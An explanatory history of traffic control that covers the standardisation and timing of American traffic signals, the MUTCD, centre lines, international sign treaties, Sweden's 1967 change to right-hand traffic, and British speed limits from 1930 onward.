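Red would go at the top and green at the bottom. The engineers advised against showing yellow when the signal changed from red to green, because waiting drivers would take it as permission to start. They accepted two-colour signals if red showed in every direction during the change.

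This was a coordination problem, like choosing a side of the road, but much cheaper to solve. The engineers thought that most existing equipment could be adapted "without excessive cost", and they asked cities to follow the standard whenever they bought replacements. A city benefited from switching because visitors would understand its lights better. But some state laws conflicted with the proposals, so the engineers also needed legislatures to amend those laws.

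The three-colour, four-way signal became the American standard in 1935, according to the University of Vermont. Traffic laws require drivers to obey what the colours mean. The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* takes those meanings from the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law for the states.

London's first electric traffic lights began working along Piccadilly in August 1926. They were meant as cues for the constables at each junction, but drivers could see them too. The Evening News reported that policemen waved drivers out of Bond Street against a red light "a hundred times a day". Central London's first large automatic system, at Trafalgar Square in 1933, ended the conflict between the lights and the policemen's signals and freed 14 officers for other work.

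### Working out the timing

The simplest automatic signal is a *fixed-time* signal, which repeats the same sequence whether or not anyone is waiting. For example, a main street and a side street might both carry traffic at 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second.

*Amber.* Suppose a driver needs *t* = 1 second to react and then slows by *a* = 10 feet per second every second. From a speed *v*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, or 44 + 97 = 141 feet. A driver who is nearer than that when amber appears has to keep going, so amber should last as long as it takes to cover 141 feet:

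*t* + *v*/2*a* = 1 + 44/20 = 3.2 seconds

If amber lasted only 2 seconds, a car could travel 88 feet before the light turned red. A driver between 88 and 141 feet from the junction could neither stop in time nor enter it legally.

A car that enters the junction at the last moment of amber still has to cross it. If the junction is 60 feet wide and the car is 20 feet long, the car must travel 80 feet to clear it, which takes 1.8 seconds. Both streets have a red light during that time, so each change takes 5 seconds, including the amber.

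*Cycle and green split.* The *cycle* is the time a signal takes to run through its full sequence of lights, and the *green split* is how the green time is divided between the streets. In a 60-second cycle, the two changes between streets might take 10 seconds, leaving 50 seconds of green. If the busiest lane carries 600 cars an hour on the main street and 400 on the side street, a fair split is 30 seconds for the main street and 20 for the side street.

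| Seconds | Main street | Side street |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | green | red |
| 30 to 33.2 | amber | red |
| 33.2 to 35 | red | red |
| 35 to 55 | red | green |
| 55 to 58.2 | red | amber |
| 58.2 to 60 | red | red |

A queue moves off at roughly one car every two seconds, so the main street can send about 15 cars per lane through each green, and 10 arrive per cycle. The side street can send 10 and gets 6 or 7, so both streets have some spare capacity.

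A longer cycle wastes less time, because the signal changes take up a quarter of a 40-second cycle but only an eighth of an 80-second one. The American Engineering Council recommended cycles between those two lengths and generally preferred short ones, partly because pedestrians were more likely to obey them. A National Safety Council committee agreed in 1937 that people who had to wait too long would cross anyway.

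A second junction lies 880 feet further along the main street. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers that distance in 20 seconds, so the second signal should turn green 20 seconds after the first. This delay is called the *offset*. A driver who does 40 miles an hour arrives in 15 seconds and meets a red light, so speeding gains nothing. When all the signals along a street change together, as they did in many cities in the 1920s, drivers are tempted to race through as many as possible before the next red.

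The offset works in only one direction. A car coming back leaves the second junction at 20 seconds and reaches the first at 40, ten seconds after its green ends, so it has to wait 20 seconds. If the junctions were 1,320 feet apart, the trip would take 30 seconds, half a cycle, and a 30-second offset would work in both directions, but few streets have junctions spaced so regularly. Chicago dealt with this on Michigan Avenue in 1934 by timing the two directions separately, but pedestrians then had to cross half the street at a time and complained about waiting in the middle.

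Signals that detect traffic avoid some needless waiting. Charles Adler installed one in Baltimore in 1928 that changed when a driver honked, and the next year he added a push button for pedestrians. The Trafalgar Square lights used pressure sensors in the road.

### What signals do to safety

Smithsonian magazine notes that the American motor vehicle death rate fell by more than half between 1914 and 1930, while traffic signals spread. The rate must be relative to the amount of traffic, because total deaths rose steeply. Cars, roads and drivers all changed in those years, so the fall is poor evidence for the effect of the signals.

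Traffic signals change the kinds of crashes at a junction as well as the number. They separate vehicles that would otherwise collide side-on, often fatally, but they also make drivers brake when the road ahead is clear, and some of those drivers get hit from behind. The benefit usually outweighs the harm at a busy junction, but a quiet one has few side-on collisions to prevent.

In 1929, engineers already suspected that cities were installing too many signals. They expected impatient drivers to ignore lights that stopped them for no reason, and then to ignore other lights too. They also thought drivers would avoid the signals by using side streets, where children were at risk. The Ohio highway department complained that nearly every "crossroad hamlet, village, and town" had installed a signal, apparently out of pride.

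*Crash Reductions Related to Traffic Signal Removal in Philadelphia* (Persaud, Hauer and colleagues, 1997) examined about 200 lightly used junctions of one-way streets where the city had replaced the lights with stop signs on every approach. Crashes fell by about 24 per cent. A likely reason is that a green light lets a driver go through at full speed, trusting that nobody will run the red, while stop signs make everyone slow down and look. The result fits the warning of 1929, but narrow one-way streets with little traffic suit stop signs well. It would be a mistake to expect the same on a wide road with heavy traffic, where drivers at a stop sign might never find a gap.

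### Warrants

In 1929 American engineers looked for a rule on how much traffic justified a signal but found none. The 1935 first edition of the MUTCD, the national manual for signs and signals, included minimum traffic volumes for installing one. Engineers call such minimum conditions *warrants*.

The Federal Highway Administration's *2009 Edition Chapter 4C. Traffic Control Signal Needs Studies* (2009) requires an engineering study of the site before anyone installs a signal, and sets out nine warrants for the engineer to consider. TxDOT's *TMUTCD Signal Warrant Analysis Guidelines* shows that the Texas state manual has the same requirement. Some warrants concern pedestrians, school crossings or nearby railway lines. The best known concerns traffic over eight hours of an average day. Where both streets have one lane each way, the usual minimum in each of those hours is 500 vehicles on the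 main street, in both directions combined, and 150 on the busier side-street approach. The junction in the timing example would easily meet this warrant if its traffic stayed at the same level for eight hours.

A city does not have to install a signal at a junction that meets a warrant. The engineer may decide that a roundabout or a stop sign would work better, or that a signal would hold up traffic at the next junction.

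The crash warrant is the most debatable. In the 2009 edition it required at least five crashes in twelve months of a type that a signal could prevent, fairly heavy traffic, and a failed attempt to solve the problem by milder means. This keeps a town from installing a signal after a single shocking accident that may have been bad luck. But residents who can see that a junction is dangerous may have to wait for more crashes before this warrant allows a signal.

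## Road markings and signs: an American manual and international treaties

Traffic signals help drivers only at junctions. Elsewhere, drivers had long known which side of the road to keep to, but on an unmarked road they had to judge where the middle was. Two drivers who each took slightly more than half the road could collide head-on at a blind bend.

### The first painted lines

Around 1600, builders near Mexico City used lighter-coloured stones to mark the middle of a road. Several places claim the first centre line of the motor age, and the American traffic engineer Gene Hawkins (2000), in *Evolution of the U.S. Pavement Marking System*, concludes that nobody can now settle the question. These are the main American candidates:

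- *Wayne County, Michigan, 1911.* Michigan Department of Transportation's *Transportation National Firsts* gives the place as River Road, near Trenton. *Edward N. Hines*, a profile on the state's website, credits the idea to Hines, the chairman of the county road commission.
- *Cincinnati, Ohio, 1911 or 1912.* The city marked lanes just inside the entrance to a park, where the road was narrow and collisions were frequent.
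- *Marquette County, Michigan, 1917.* The road from Marquette to Negaunee became the first state highway with a centre line.
- *Multnomah County, Oregon, 1917.* The sheriff thought white paint was too hard to see and used yellow.
- *Indio, California, 1917 or later.* June McCarroll, a doctor, painted a white stripe along the road herself.

McCarroll had met a large truck on a narrow road in 1917, and her Model T ended up in a sandy ditch, according to Historical Marker Database's *Dr. June Robertson McCarroll*. She then lobbied California to paint centre lines everywhere, and ASCE Texas Section's *History of the Centerline on Texas Roads* says the state agreed in 1924. Hawkins gives 1924 as the date of the Indio line, perhaps confusing it with the state's decision. He also writes that Wayne County's lines may date from 1911 but were certainly in place by 1922. Michigan still has the better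 claim to be first, though McCarroll did more to turn a local practice into state policy.

Britain's first white lines are equally hard to date. One common account puts them on dangerous bends at Ashford in Kent in 1914. Another puts them in Sutton Coldfield, near Birmingham, where the council painted a line at Maney Corner in 1921 after residents complained about reckless driving. The Ministry of Transport issued guidance on white lines in 1926, but the double white lines that drivers must not cross gained legal force only in 1959.

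### Two American manuals

In the early 1920s, American motor clubs, towns and state highway departments all put up their own signs. In the autumn of 1922, three highway officials from Minnesota, Wisconsin and Indiana toured several states looking for a common system. Hawkins, in *Evolution of the MUTCD*, describes the plan that an association of Mississippi Valley states agreed on the following year. The shape of a sign would tell the driver how serious the danger was:

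1. *Circle.* A railway crossing.
2. *Octagon.* Stop.
3. *Diamond.* A hazard that requires a lower speed, such as a sharp bend.
4. *Square.* A place that calls for caution.
5. *Rectangle.* Directions and regulations.

The officials used round and eight-sided signs for the worst dangers partly to save metal, because they expected to need fewer of those signs. Cutting a circle from a square sheet wastes 21 per cent of the metal and cutting an octagon wastes 17 per cent, while a diamond wastes none because it is a square turned on its corner. The standard width was 24 inches, the largest that the embossing machines of the time could handle.

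The American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO) adopted the shapes in 1924 and chose black on yellow for warnings. It rejected red because drivers could not see it well enough by headlight. In January 1927 it published the scheme in a national manual that covered only signs on rural roads.

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, addressed the problem in cities. Although he had no authority over streets, he held the first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in Washington in December 1924. Others followed in 1926 and 1930. Insurers, the National Safety Council, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and city engineers took part. The conference accepted an offer from the American Engineering Council to survey city practice, and used the results for an urban manual in 1930. The survey also helped to settle the colours of traffic lights.

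The two manuals agreed on most signs but differed in a few respects:

| | Rural manual, 1927 | Urban manual, 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Signs | Signs, signals, markings and safety zones |
| **Sign width** | 24 inches | 18 inches allowed |
| **Stop sign** | Black on yellow | Red on yellow |
| **X-shaped sign at railway crossings** | No | Yes |

Both stop signs were yellow octagons, so drivers could cope with either. Officials had more difficulty, because they had two national standards to choose from on a road that ran from the country into a town.

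### The joint committee and the manual of 1935

AASHO and Hoover's conference set up a joint committee, which first met in March 1932. According to NCUTCD's *History of the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2022), it had 15 members, seven from AASHO and eight from the conference. They came from the federal Bureau of Public Roads, the American Automobile Association, the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company and the Pennsylvania Railroad, among others. The insurer and the railway had to pay for collisions, so both had reasons to want clear signs.

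The members first thought that merging the manuals would be an editing job. Hawkins finds only three points in serious dispute: the colour code, how to make signs visible at night, and whether towns could use smaller signs. The Bureau of Public Roads ran tests to help settle them. Black on yellow was much easier to read by day than black on white. Ordinary painted signs were inadequate at night. Glass reflectors helped, especially around the border, where they let drivers see the sign's shape from a distance.

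The committee finished the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD) in 1935. It kept the yellow stop sign and allowed either black or red letters, which satisfied both sides. It followed the rural manual on size, setting a minimum of 24 inches. It also recommended lighting up the outlines of the most important warning signs. Outlines alone proved inadequate for warning drivers, so a 1939 revision required the main message to be visible at night too.

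Demand was so high that the publishers replaced the mimeographed first version with a printed one in 1937. But nobody had to follow the manual unless a state or city made it law. The committee could only say in the manual that it "deplores the independent procedure of certain jurisdictions" (quoted in Kittelson).

### How the manual became binding

The federal government made the manual compulsory by tying it to highway funding. Congress had prepared for this in a highway funding Act of 1944, and in 1961 the Bureau of Public Roads required every sign, signal and marking on federally aided highways to conform to the new edition. Hawkins calls this the first link between the manual and federal funds. For the previous 26 years, the manual had been a voluntary standard at the national level.

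The Highway Safety Act of 1966 extended the requirement to other roads. The Federal Highway Administration's *2009 Edition Introduction* (2009) explains that, under this Act, the Secretary of Transportation ordered that devices on all streets and highways open to public travel substantially conform to federal standards. The manual went from a voluntary standard to a general duty without a stage of compulsory reporting. Signs stand in public view, so an official could check whether a town complied by looking at them.

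The joint committee wrote every edition of the manual up to 1961 and drafted the next, but the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) took over the manual in 1971. The committee then served as an official adviser until 1979, when the government ended its sponsorship as part of President Carter's cuts to advisory bodies. Its members formed an independent committee, which now comments on proposed changes as any member of the public can.

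The current rules are in eCFR's *Traffic Control Devices on Federal-Aid and Other Streets and Highways*. The manual applies even to privately owned roads if the public can use them freely, such as those within shopping centres, but not to car parks. Its provisions have three levels of force:

- *Standard ("shall").* A state must include these in its own manual. Federal officials may allow an exception for an older state law if it creates no safety concern.
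- *Guidance ("should").* A state must include these too, unless it can justify leaving them out, for example with an engineering study.
- *Option ("may").* A road authority is free to decide.

The 1971 edition was the first to define these verbs, though earlier editions had used them. The distinction lets one document contain both law and advice. Engineers must follow a standard but can depart from guidance if they have a reason.

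Road authorities are responsible for complying, and the main sanction is financial. A state may not fully open a road project built with federal aid until the proper signs, signals and markings are in place and working. Federal funds can cover up to the full construction cost of eligible markings and signals.

### Changing a standard that everyone has to follow

A rule that fixes the design of a sign can keep out better designs. The FHWA deals with this by letting road authorities try new devices before it changes the manual:

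1. *Experiment.* A road authority asks for permission to try a device and studies the results.
2. *Interim approval.* If the evidence is good and the FHWA intends to add the device to the manual, it may let other authorities use it. Each must apply in writing and accept the conditions.
3. *Rulemaking.* The FHWA publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule.
4. *State adoption.* States have two years to adopt the change.
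5. *Replacement.* The FHWA may set a date by which authorities must replace particular old devices. Others can stay until they wear out or the authority upgrades them.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Interim Approvals Issued by FHWA* shows that the time between interim approval and inclusion in the manual can vary widely. A flashing yellow arrow for left turns got interim approval in March 2006 and was added to the manual in 2009. Green paint for cycle lanes got interim approval in April 2011 but was not added until the December 2023 edition. An alternative version of the crash warrant for traffic signals, approved in 2017, was added in the same edition.

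Interim approval is also reversible, which suits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. The FHWA approved a road-sign typeface called Clearview in 2004, withdrew the approval in January 2016 and restored it in March 2018. In December 2017 it also withdrew approval from a rapidly flashing beacon for pedestrian crossings, because the device was patented. Existing beacons could stay, but a city that had planned to install new ones had to stop until the FHWA issued a new approval three months later.

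Deadlines for replacing signs can be expensive for small towns, which may have to discard signs that have years of use left. In 2012 the FHWA revised the deadlines in the 2009 edition to let local governments spend scarce money according to local conditions and the useful life of their equipment (Federal Register, 2012). The drawback is that old and new designs remain on the road together for longer.

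In 2021 Congress ordered an update to the manual within 18 months and another every four years (Federal Highway Administration, 2026). The Federal Highway Administration had already proposed a revision in December 2020, in *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2020). It published the 11th edition on 19 December 2023, seven months after the deadline and 14 years after the previous edition. It issued technical corrections in March 2026.

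States had until 18 January 2026 to adopt the new edition. Kittelson's *State MUTCD adoption* lists 21 states using the national manual alone, 19 adding a supplement and 10 with their own manual, though this includes some plans that states had not completed by June 2026. *The 11th edition of the MUTCD, two years later*, from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, says that regional federal offices review these documents separately and may reach inconsistent decisions. It also reports that Texas added a clause against decorative crossings to its final manual in November 2025 without including it in the draft for public comment. NACTO thinks the national manual often puts the flow of vehicles ahead of safety, but its complaint about inconsistent review doesn't depend on that view.

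### The yellow centre line

American engineers argued for decades about the colour of the centre line. The first Hoover conference wanted white centre lines only where it was dangerous to be on the left, such as on bends and hill crests, so a white line would have been a warning. Elsewhere, a black line could show the middle.

The 1935 manual allowed white, yellow or black markings, whichever stood out best against the road. It required centre lines at hill crests and bends where drivers could see less than 500 feet ahead, and on roads more than 40 feet wide. States that painted centre lines everywhere had to use a distinctive marking at the dangerous points, and the committee suggested a double line.

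| Edition | Ordinary centre line, two-lane road | Line that prohibits overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| **1935** | White, yellow or black | Distinctive line, preferably double |
| **1942** | White, yellow or black, with white replacing black | Yellow |
| **1948** | White | Yellow recommended, white allowed |
| **1961** | White | Yellow |
| **1971** | Yellow | Yellow |

The 1942 wartime edition reserved yellow for kerbs and for lines that drivers must not cross. Yellow paint contained chromium, which the armed forces needed, so the committee told road authorities to use duller earth pigments rather than change these lines to white.

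Colour was the most controversial question for the 1948 edition. The committee polled the state highway departments twice and still allowed white as an alternative to yellow for the no-overtaking line. In 1961 it required yellow and gave three reasons: yellow contrasted with the ordinary white line, drivers already associated it with warnings, and more than two-thirds of the states used it. The last reason resembles the way a convention spreads once a majority has adopted it.

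The 1971 change was more fundamental because it gave yellow a new meaning. A yellow line, which had meant that drivers must not cross, now separated traffic moving in opposite directions, and its pattern, solid or broken, showed whether drivers could overtake. White lines separated lanes going the same way. In 1978 the FHWA extended this use of yellow to the left-hand edge line of divided highways, so a driver who sees yellow on the right is probably going the wrong way.

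The manual did not require centre lines along ordinary stretches of busy road until January 2000, 89 years after the claimed date of the line on River Road. It then made them compulsory on main roads at least 20 feet wide with 6,000 or more vehicles a day, and on any two-way road with three or more lanes.

Around the same time, engineers considered abandoning yellow. Using a single colour would have simplified the supply of paint, and white markings can reflect more light. Hawkins, Parham and Womack (2004), in *Driver Understanding of Potential All-White Pavement Marking Patterns*, surveyed drivers about possible all-white designs. Including a solid stripe in the centre line raised the share who understood that the road was two-way to about 85 per cent, but changing the width of the lines or the gaps between them did not work well. Yellow was by then useful mainly because drivers had learned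 what it meant, and the researchers advised against an all-white system, which would have needed a large campaign to teach them.

### Do lines prevent crashes?

A Federal Highway Administration review of research on markings reports that the early studies, which compared roads before and after lines were painted, all found fewer crashes afterward, but it calls their statistical methods naive. Authorities tend to treat a road after a bad year, and a bad year is often partly chance. Suppose a road that averages 10 crashes a year has 15 one year, and the county then paints a line. If the next year brings the usual 10, the line appears to have prevented a third of the crashes even if it did nothing.

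A better method, *empirical Bayes*, estimates how many crashes to expect without the change by combining the road's own record with the average for similar roads. If similar roads also average 10 crashes and the analyst gives that figure a weight of 0.6 and the road's own count of 15 a weight of 0.4, the expected number is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12. The apparent benefit falls from 33 per cent to 17 per cent. More years of data reduce the remaining error.

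In a 2012 study, *Safety Effects of Wider Edge Lines on Rural, Two-Lane Highways*, Park, Carlson and colleagues used this method for Kansas, which had widened its edge lines from 4 to 6 inches. In Michigan, which had made the same change across the state, they looked for a break in the crash trend. In Illinois, they compared roads with 5-inch and 4-inch lines. They estimated that wider lines were associated with about 18 per cent fewer crashes in Kansas, 27 per cent fewer in Michigan and 30 per cent fewer in Illinois.

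None of the three states chose its roads at random, so other differences may explain part of the result. But the three methods have different weaknesses, and it would be a coincidence if they all erred in the same direction. The study is better evidence for the effect of making a line easier to see than for the effect of adding one to a road without one.

The FHWA review accepts the benefit on rural two-lane roads but finds no clear benefit on multilane divided highways. It also reports that lines up to 6 inches wide hardly change drivers' speed or position on two-lane roads. Wider lines may therefore help mainly in rare moments that would barely affect the average position of traffic, such as when a tired driver drifts towards the verge at night.

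### International treaties, 1909 to 1968

In Europe a motorist could pass through several countries and languages in a day, so governments began with treaties on pictorial warning signs. The Paris convention of October 1909 set out four symbols, for a bend, a crossroads, a level crossing and an uneven road. The signs were to be placed about 250 metres before the hazard. The convention also created an international certificate for cars and drivers, so that border officials would not have to reinspect every vehicle.

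Another convention in 1926 made the triangle the shape for danger. In 1931, governments meeting in Geneva under the League of Nations agreed on a fuller system of triangles for danger, circles for orders and prohibitions, and rectangles for information. American officials had also given shapes meanings, but they used shape to show the degree of danger, while the Geneva system used it to distinguish warnings from orders.

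After the Second World War, the United Nations tried to create one system for the world. Its 1949 conference in Geneva produced a convention on road traffic and a separate protocol on signs, because governments could agree on much of the convention but not on the signs. The United States joined the convention but not the protocol, which mostly followed the European system. Experts then drafted a compromise, but it never came into force.

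The Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals of November 1968 succeeded by allowing alternatives. A country that joins has to declare which it will use:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger warning** | Triangle with a red border | Yellow diamond with a black border |
| **Stop** | Red octagon with "STOP" in white | Red-bordered circle containing an inverted triangle |

The convention came into force in 1978 and has about 70 parties, including most of Europe as well as India, Pakistan and Chile. The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China and Ireland have not joined. Ireland's yellow diamond warning signs make it an exception in western Europe. A companion treaty of 1968 covers the conduct of drivers and the condition of vehicles, and governments have since amended it to allow for automated driving.

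### Why two families of signs survive

The two systems have borrowed from each other. A 1954 revision of the American manual introduced the "yield" sign. A keystone shape was the favourite until the committee chose the triangle that Europeans used, which Hawkins says was probably the manual's first concession to international uniformity. The same revision changed the stop sign to red, because manufacturers now had red finishes that did not fade. Many European countries later adopted the American octagon, and the 1971 American manual replaced many words with symbols. Britain had moved to the continental system in 1965, three years before the Vienna convention.

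Complete agreement would bring fairly small benefits. Two drivers who keep to different sides of the road will collide, but a visitor who sees an unfamiliar yellow diamond can usually guess that it is a warning, especially if it contains a picture of a bend. Most American drivers also rarely drive in Europe. Replacing millions of signs would cost the same however few foreigners read them, and local drivers would have to get used to the new ones. State control of American roads adds a political obstacle, since a treaty would limit what states could put in their own manuals.

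Road markings still differ between countries for similar reasons. The Vienna convention accepts both white and yellow lines. Most European countries use white down the middle of the road, but Norway uses yellow to separate opposing traffic, as the United States does.

### Sweden changes sides, 3 September 1967

Sweden had stronger reasons to change its rule. Swedes drove on the left, while drivers in Norway and Finland, across long land borders, kept to the right. About nine in ten Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, so drivers sat nearest the verge and could not see past the vehicle in front when they wanted to overtake on a two-lane road.

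In a non-binding referendum in October 1955, 83 per cent of voters chose to keep driving on the left and only about 15 per cent wanted to change. Parliament nevertheless voted for the change in 1963 by a large majority. Traffic was growing, so every year of delay would have made the conversion more expensive.

A state commission spent four years on the preparations:

- *Roads.* Workers rebuilt junctions, moved bus stops and changed about 360,000 signs. They painted new white lines beside the old yellow ones and covered them with black tape until the day.
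- *Vehicles.* Bus companies bought about 1,000 new buses with doors on the right and added doors to some 8,000 old ones. Several cities took the opportunity to close their tramways, and motorists had to replace headlamps that would have dazzled oncoming drivers.
- *People.* Every household received a booklet. The campaign put its logo, a large H for *höger* (right), on products as ordinary as milk cartons, and held a song contest.

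On Sunday 3 September most private traffic had to stay off the roads from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m., and for longer in some cities. At 4.50 a.m. the vehicles still on the road stopped, moved carefully to the right and waited until 5 a.m. to set off again. The whole change cost about 628 million kronor (some $120 million at the time), or roughly 80 kronor per inhabitant. Motorists paid for it through a special vehicle tax.

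Police recorded 157 minor accidents across the country that day, 32 of them with injuries. On the Monday there were 125, when previous Mondays had brought between 130 and 198, and nobody died. Insurance claims for motor accidents fell by about 40 per cent but were back to normal within six weeks. The annual deaths took longer to recover:

| Year | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
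| Killed | 1,313 | 1,077 | 1,262 | 1,275 | 1,307 |

Road deaths in Sweden were 18 per cent lower in 1967 than in 1966. Swedes drove on the right for only the last four months of 1967, so the annual totals cannot isolate the effect of the change. Lower temporary speed limits and the publicity probably helped, and many drivers were nervous and took more care. By 1970 deaths were almost back to the 1966 level. If overtaking had become much safer because drivers sat nearer the middle of the road, some of the improvement should have lasted, although growing traffic could have hidden it.

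## Speed limits and pedestrian crossings in Britain, 1930 to the present

For a quarter of a century, British drivers ignored the 20 mph speed limit in the Motor Car Act 1903. Parliament abolished the limit for private cars in 1930 but, with deaths rising again, passed a new one for towns in 1934.

### Why Parliament abolished the limit

The Royal Commission of 1905 to 1906 wanted to replace the general speed limit with the offence of reckless driving, and a second commission recommended the same in 1929. Herbert Morrison, the Labour Minister of Transport, put the proposal to the Commons on 18 February 1930. He said motorists were not keeping to the existing limit (Hansard, 1930). He doubted that a single member of the House observed it, and thought legislators should not keep a law they meant to break. The public did not support the limit, so the police mostly did not enforce it. When they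 did set speed traps, the Automobile Association sent patrols to warn its members. *To the Limit*, a history of British speed limits, gives this as the reason the association was founded.

Some critics wanted to raise the limit to 30, 35 or 40 mph instead. Morrison objected that drivers would take any official number as a safe speed, when even 10 mph could be dangerous on a blind corner. He wanted them to judge the conditions for themselves.

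The Road Traffic Act 1930 still placed some restrictions on drivers. Dangerous driving now carried up to four months in prison or a £50 fine for a first offence, and careless driving became a new, lesser offence. Drivers had to insure against injuring other people. Heavy vehicles kept their speed limits because they did more damage in a collision and wore out the road, and because employers might press their drivers to hurry. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026) in *The red flag (not that one)*, exaggerates when he calls the period an "experiment in motoring anarchy". But the new offences mainly punished bad driving after it had happened. As Interwar London (2021) points out, the policy depended on responsible drivers at a time when nobody had to learn to drive.

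### Deaths from 1926 to 1934

The national count of road deaths began in 1926, so Parliament could track how the number changed afterwards. The figures up to 1931 come from Hansard's *Road Accidents*, and the later ones come from a breakdown in Hansard (1935). Other official counts differ by a few dozen deaths.

| Year | Killed | On foot | Cycling | Share on foot or cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
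| 1926 | 4,886 | – | – | – |
| 1927 | 5,329 | – | – | – |
| 1928 | 6,138 | – | – | – |
| 1929 | 6,696 | – | – | – |
| 1930 | 7,305 | – | – | – |
| 1931 | 6,691 | – | – | – |
| 1932 | 6,651 | 3,385 | 1,046 | 67% |
| 1933 | 7,188 | 3,504 | 1,354 | 68% |
| 1934 | 7,323 | 3,529 | 1,536 | 69% |

Motorists pointed to the Act's first two years. Motor Sport's *Speed Limits* credited the Act with a substantial fall in deaths, although its own figures showed a 16 per cent rise in the number of people injured. The Spectator (1933) concluded more cautiously that abolishing the speed limit had not in itself made the roads more dangerous, and thought a limit in villages might still be reasonable.

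In April 1934 an MP asked whether the fall in 1931 proved that a speed limit was useless. The government's spokesman declined to draw a conclusion, noting that 1930 had been a very bad year (Hansard, 1934). Some fall was therefore likely anyway, and there were also 3 per cent fewer vehicles in 1931.

The later rise in deaths is also weak evidence against abolishing the limit. Hardly anyone had obeyed it, so removing it can't have changed speeds much. Cyclists accounted for 490 of the 672 extra deaths between 1932 and 1934, possibly because more people were cycling. The figures did show that the new penalties had not brought the improvement Parliament had hoped for, and that most of the people killed had not been in a motor vehicle.

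### The Road Traffic Act 1934

Oliver Stanley, who was Minister of Transport by then, agreed with Morrison about the old limit but proposed a new one of 30 mph in built-up areas only. In a speech recorded in Hansard, he based his case on pedestrians' mistakes. A child might run into the road, or a woman might step off the pavement with an umbrella over her face. A driver doing 45 mph might believe he was being perfectly careful and still kill her, and a coroner would probably find her at fault. Stanley asked, "But does it really matter very much whose fault it was?"

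Stopping distances support his argument. Assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier amber-light calculation, a car needs 141 feet to stop from 30 mph and 342 feet from 50 mph. At the point where the slower car has stopped, the faster one is still doing about 43 mph. Three quarters of pedestrian deaths happened in built-up areas, and about half of the pedestrians killed were children or old people.

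The Royal Commission of 1929 had rejected a speed limit for built-up areas, partly because nobody could say where a built-up area began. Stanley used street lighting to decide where the limit applied. Any road with a system of street lamps had the limit unless the authorities exempted it, as they might for a lit bypass in open country. They could also apply the limit to an unlit village street. Drivers could see the lamps for themselves, and the country needed fewer signs.

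Oxford introduced an experimental 30 mph limit in November 1933, and within five months the police had prosecuted 164 people for breaking it. According to *To the Limit*, only two of them also faced a charge of reckless driving. Sir William Brass, an MP who opposed the limit, inferred that the other 162 had not endangered anybody. The number of prosecutions cannot settle that, because a driver may speed through a town many times without meeting a child in the road.

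Brass also complained that associations of local councils had opposed limits in built-up areas. Stanley admitted in Hansard (1934) that he had not consulted them. Another member called the limit absurd because it would be too fast in some places and too slow in others. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Activities* (1934) reported in May that members in committee had exempted the hours from midnight to 5 a.m., arguing that drivers would ignore the limit then anyway. Parliament later dropped the exemption. The Commons voted 187 to 30 against removing the limit altogether.

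Pedestrians had a smaller lobby, and the Pedestrians' Association was founded only in 1929, but the casualty figures gave its allies in Parliament a strong case. The bill also provided for marked pedestrian crossings outside London.

### Enforcement

The limit came into force on 18 March 1935. By the end of the year the police had brought 77,365 cases for breaking it in built-up areas, according to Hansard (1936). That is roughly one for every 30 motor vehicles in the country. Courts could not imprison a driver for speeding, but they normally had to record the conviction on the licence.

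Most enforcement in London came from traffic patrols, who followed a car and read their own speedometers. The police checked these instruments twice a day by timing the patrol car over a measured distance. An MP said speedometer manufacturers thought the method unsound, but the Home Secretary did not accept this (Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Topics*). A stronger complaint was that some councils had not put up their signs. In June 1935 an MP told the Commons that the police were prosecuting people on roads with no signs (Hansard (1935)).

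London prosecutions fell from 45,870 in the year to April 1936 to 31,507 in 1937. The 1937 fines reported in Hansard (1938) averaged about £1 6s. per prosecution. The fall could mean that more drivers kept to the limit or that fewer policemen were checking. Either way, the law was very different from the one Morrison had described, which almost everybody broke with the tolerance of the police.

### What reduced deaths in 1935?

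Road deaths fell to 6,521 in 1935, about 800 (11 per cent) fewer than in 1934, while the number of vehicles rose. Leslie Hore-Belisha, Stanley's successor, gave the 1935 figure in a broadcast reported in United Press Association's *Roads Safer*. The Press and Journal's anniversary article on the driving test gives the fall as a thousand, which is too high.

The timing suggests that the new limit, or something introduced with it, reduced deaths. Hansard (1935) compares the 39 weeks to 8 December 1935 with the same weeks of 1934. The 1935 period starts within about a week of the limit. Deaths fell from 5,584 to 4,885, or 12.5 per cent. Subtracting these figures from the annual totals leaves a fall of about 6 per cent for the other 13 weeks, most of which came before the limit. This difference is weaker evidence for the limit itself because the driving test, the new crossings and the safety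 campaign overlapped with it. One MP wondered whether people were now too frightened to go out on the roads, but Hore-Belisha said he had not noticed this.

Deaths fell slightly further in 1936, to 6,489, although the number of people injured rose by 3 per cent. One would expect this pattern if cars were hitting people at lower speeds. The outbreak of war in September 1939 makes the longer-term effect hard to judge. Deaths reached 9,169 in 1941, during the blackout.

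Some local changes were much larger. On four London roads with special measures, deaths fell by 53.5 per cent in six months and pedestrian deaths fell by 75 per cent. But officials had chosen those roads because of their bad accident records, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Accidents due to pedal cycles on the same roads rose by 39.5 per cent.

The limit probably deserves a good part of the credit for 1935, though nobody can separate its effect cleanly from the other changes.

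### Temporary limits that stayed

Stanley presented the 30 mph limit as an experiment. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Activities* (1934) reported in July that he had given it an end date, and that he hoped a future minister would by then have solid facts to justify keeping it. Morrison had warned in 1930 that such dates mean little. Parliament had passed the Motor Car Act 1903 to last three years, then kept renewing it because it lacked time to write a better one, and the 30 mph limit also stayed in force after its end date.

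Cars had no speed limit on the open road until December 1965. After a series of pile-ups in fog on the new motorways, Tom Fraser, the Minister of Transport, imposed an experimental limit of 70 mph for four months. The Times worried that general limits would make drivers drowsy and inattentive. Ministers extended the experiment while they studied accidents, and kept the limit after finding an improvement.

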